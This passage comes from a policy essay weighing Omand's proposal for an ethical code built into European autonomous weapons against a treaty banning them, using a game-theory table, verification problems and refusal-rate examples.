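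Supporters of a treaty have already started looking for another forum. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to declare at the UN General Assembly's autumn session that they intended to start negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold talks on autonomous weapons in New York. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW. A treaty made outside it would not bind Russia, but it could bind most of Europe, and Omand's conclusion is about what European forces should do.

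### Does a rival's weapon justify the same weapon?

Part of Omand's third step has the structure of a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose Europe and a rival each decide whether to field autonomous weapons. The invented numbers below measure how secure each side is, with Europe's listed first.

| | Rival refrains | Rival fields them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Europe fields them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

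Whatever the rival does, Europe scores one point more by fielding the weapons. The rival is in the same position, so both field them and end up with 2 points each, although each would have scored 3 if both had refrained. Omand's reasoning is sound if the rival has already made a choice that nobody can change. But the same table shows why governments sign arms control treaties, which are meant to move both sides from 2 points to 3.

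A treaty can do this only if each side can detect cheating, which is very difficult with autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs human permission to attack, and a software update could add or remove that requirement overnight. Controls on parts would not help much either. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

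The difficulty of verifying compliance with a treaty is probably the best argument for Omand's pessimism, though he does not make it. Investigators can sometimes establish after an attack whether a person was controlling the weapon, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, where the missing antenna showed that nobody could have been steering it. A treaty that relied on such investigations would catch some violations after people had died, which is roughly how the rest of the law of war works.

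The table also treats "autonomous weapons" as a single purchase. A warship facing a drone swarm needs a weapon that can shoot the drones down, and a European drone that hunts Russian soldiers would not protect the ship. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that a treaty would not prevent countries from developing defences. If defensive systems recovered most of the security that Europe loses by refraining, Europe would have much less reason to buy the other kinds.

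Jamming is a stronger reason than deterrence to match a rival's weapons more exactly. An army whose attack drones all need a working link may lose them to jamming while its enemy's drones get through. This applies to attacks on artillery and supply lines, and Omand would have to show that fibre-optic cables and targets chosen before launch would not be enough for most of these attacks. Deterrence might also be a reason, since an enemy may hesitate if it expects an attack of the same kind, but the damage it fears depends little on whether a person approved each strike.

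### What an ethical code would cost in battle

Omand assumes that European forces can have AI-powered weapons that are both effective and ethical. If checking targets against the code slowed a weapon down or made it reject good targets, a rival without a code would have an advantage, and European commanders would want to loosen their own.

Suppose a code makes an attack drone turn away from 10 per cent of genuine military targets because their identification is uncertain. A force that wants to hit 90 targets would then need to find 100, and the drones that turned away might run out of battery and be lost. Ten extra drones are cheap at a few hundred dollars each, but the consequences are worse if a missed target is a launcher that fires on a town an hour later.

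The same refusal rate would be disastrous on a warship. If 30 drones attack and the ship's system does not fire at 10 per cent of them, three reach the ship untouched. But the code should cause far fewer refusals over open water, where there are few civilians and the targets are machines. It would cause the most in towns, where the attacker can usually wait.

Some of the checks would help the force that carries them out. A drone that recognises friendly vehicles and verifies its own position wastes fewer explosives and kills fewer of its own side's soldiers. Small Wars Journal also argues that control over lethal force makes it easier for allies to fight together. But a rule about surrendering soldiers mostly protects the enemy, and a force keeps it because the law and ordinary decency require it.

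An ethical code would make civilians near European strikes safer even if Russia never adopted one, though it would not protect civilians in Zaporizhzhia from Russian strikes. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Omand does not suggest otherwise, and his proposal is much better than answering lawless drones with more of them. But Russia's weapons cannot excuse Europe from its duties, so even if Europe needs an autonomous weapon, that need does not make the weapon lawful.

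### A code in place of a treaty

Omand writes that nobody needs to invent new ethics because the law of war already contains what is required. Russia gave a similar reason in Geneva for needing no new treaty. Omand's conclusion is more demanding, since he wants the existing rules built into the machine, with a record of how it applied them. But a government that wanted to avoid binding rules could still quote him and announce that its weapons had an ethical code.

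A national code has some weaknesses that a treaty could reduce. The government that writes the code can change it, probably in secret and probably in the middle of a war, when a rival's faster weapons make every check seem like a disadvantage. Omand wants the weights to be adaptive, which would make the change easy. Under a treaty, a government making such a change would at least have to break a public promise or withdraw openly, as Finland and Poland did from the landmine treaty.

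A treaty could also cover people whom a code does not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the expert group's September report gives no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but he thinks it leaves a gap once jamming cuts the link, because liability then depends only on the instructions people gave before launch. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies. Omand's code would provide neither, although his logs could supply some of the evidence.

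Writing in Small Wars Journal, Mako takes a middle position. He thinks adversaries might ignore or circumvent a total ban, so he wants the United States to press for international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability. Much of Omand's proposal would fit into such standards. But Mako would keep human judgement in every lethal decision, whereas Omand would give that up when there is too little time for it.

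The code and the treaty are compatible, because a treaty could require every party's weapons to have certain fixed prohibitions and to keep records that survive an attack. Britain could propose such a treaty when the expert group meets again in 2027, though Omand has not said whether he would support it. Russia and the United States removed traceability from the text in September, and either could block this proposal too, but it would have to object to the record-keeping requirement to do so.
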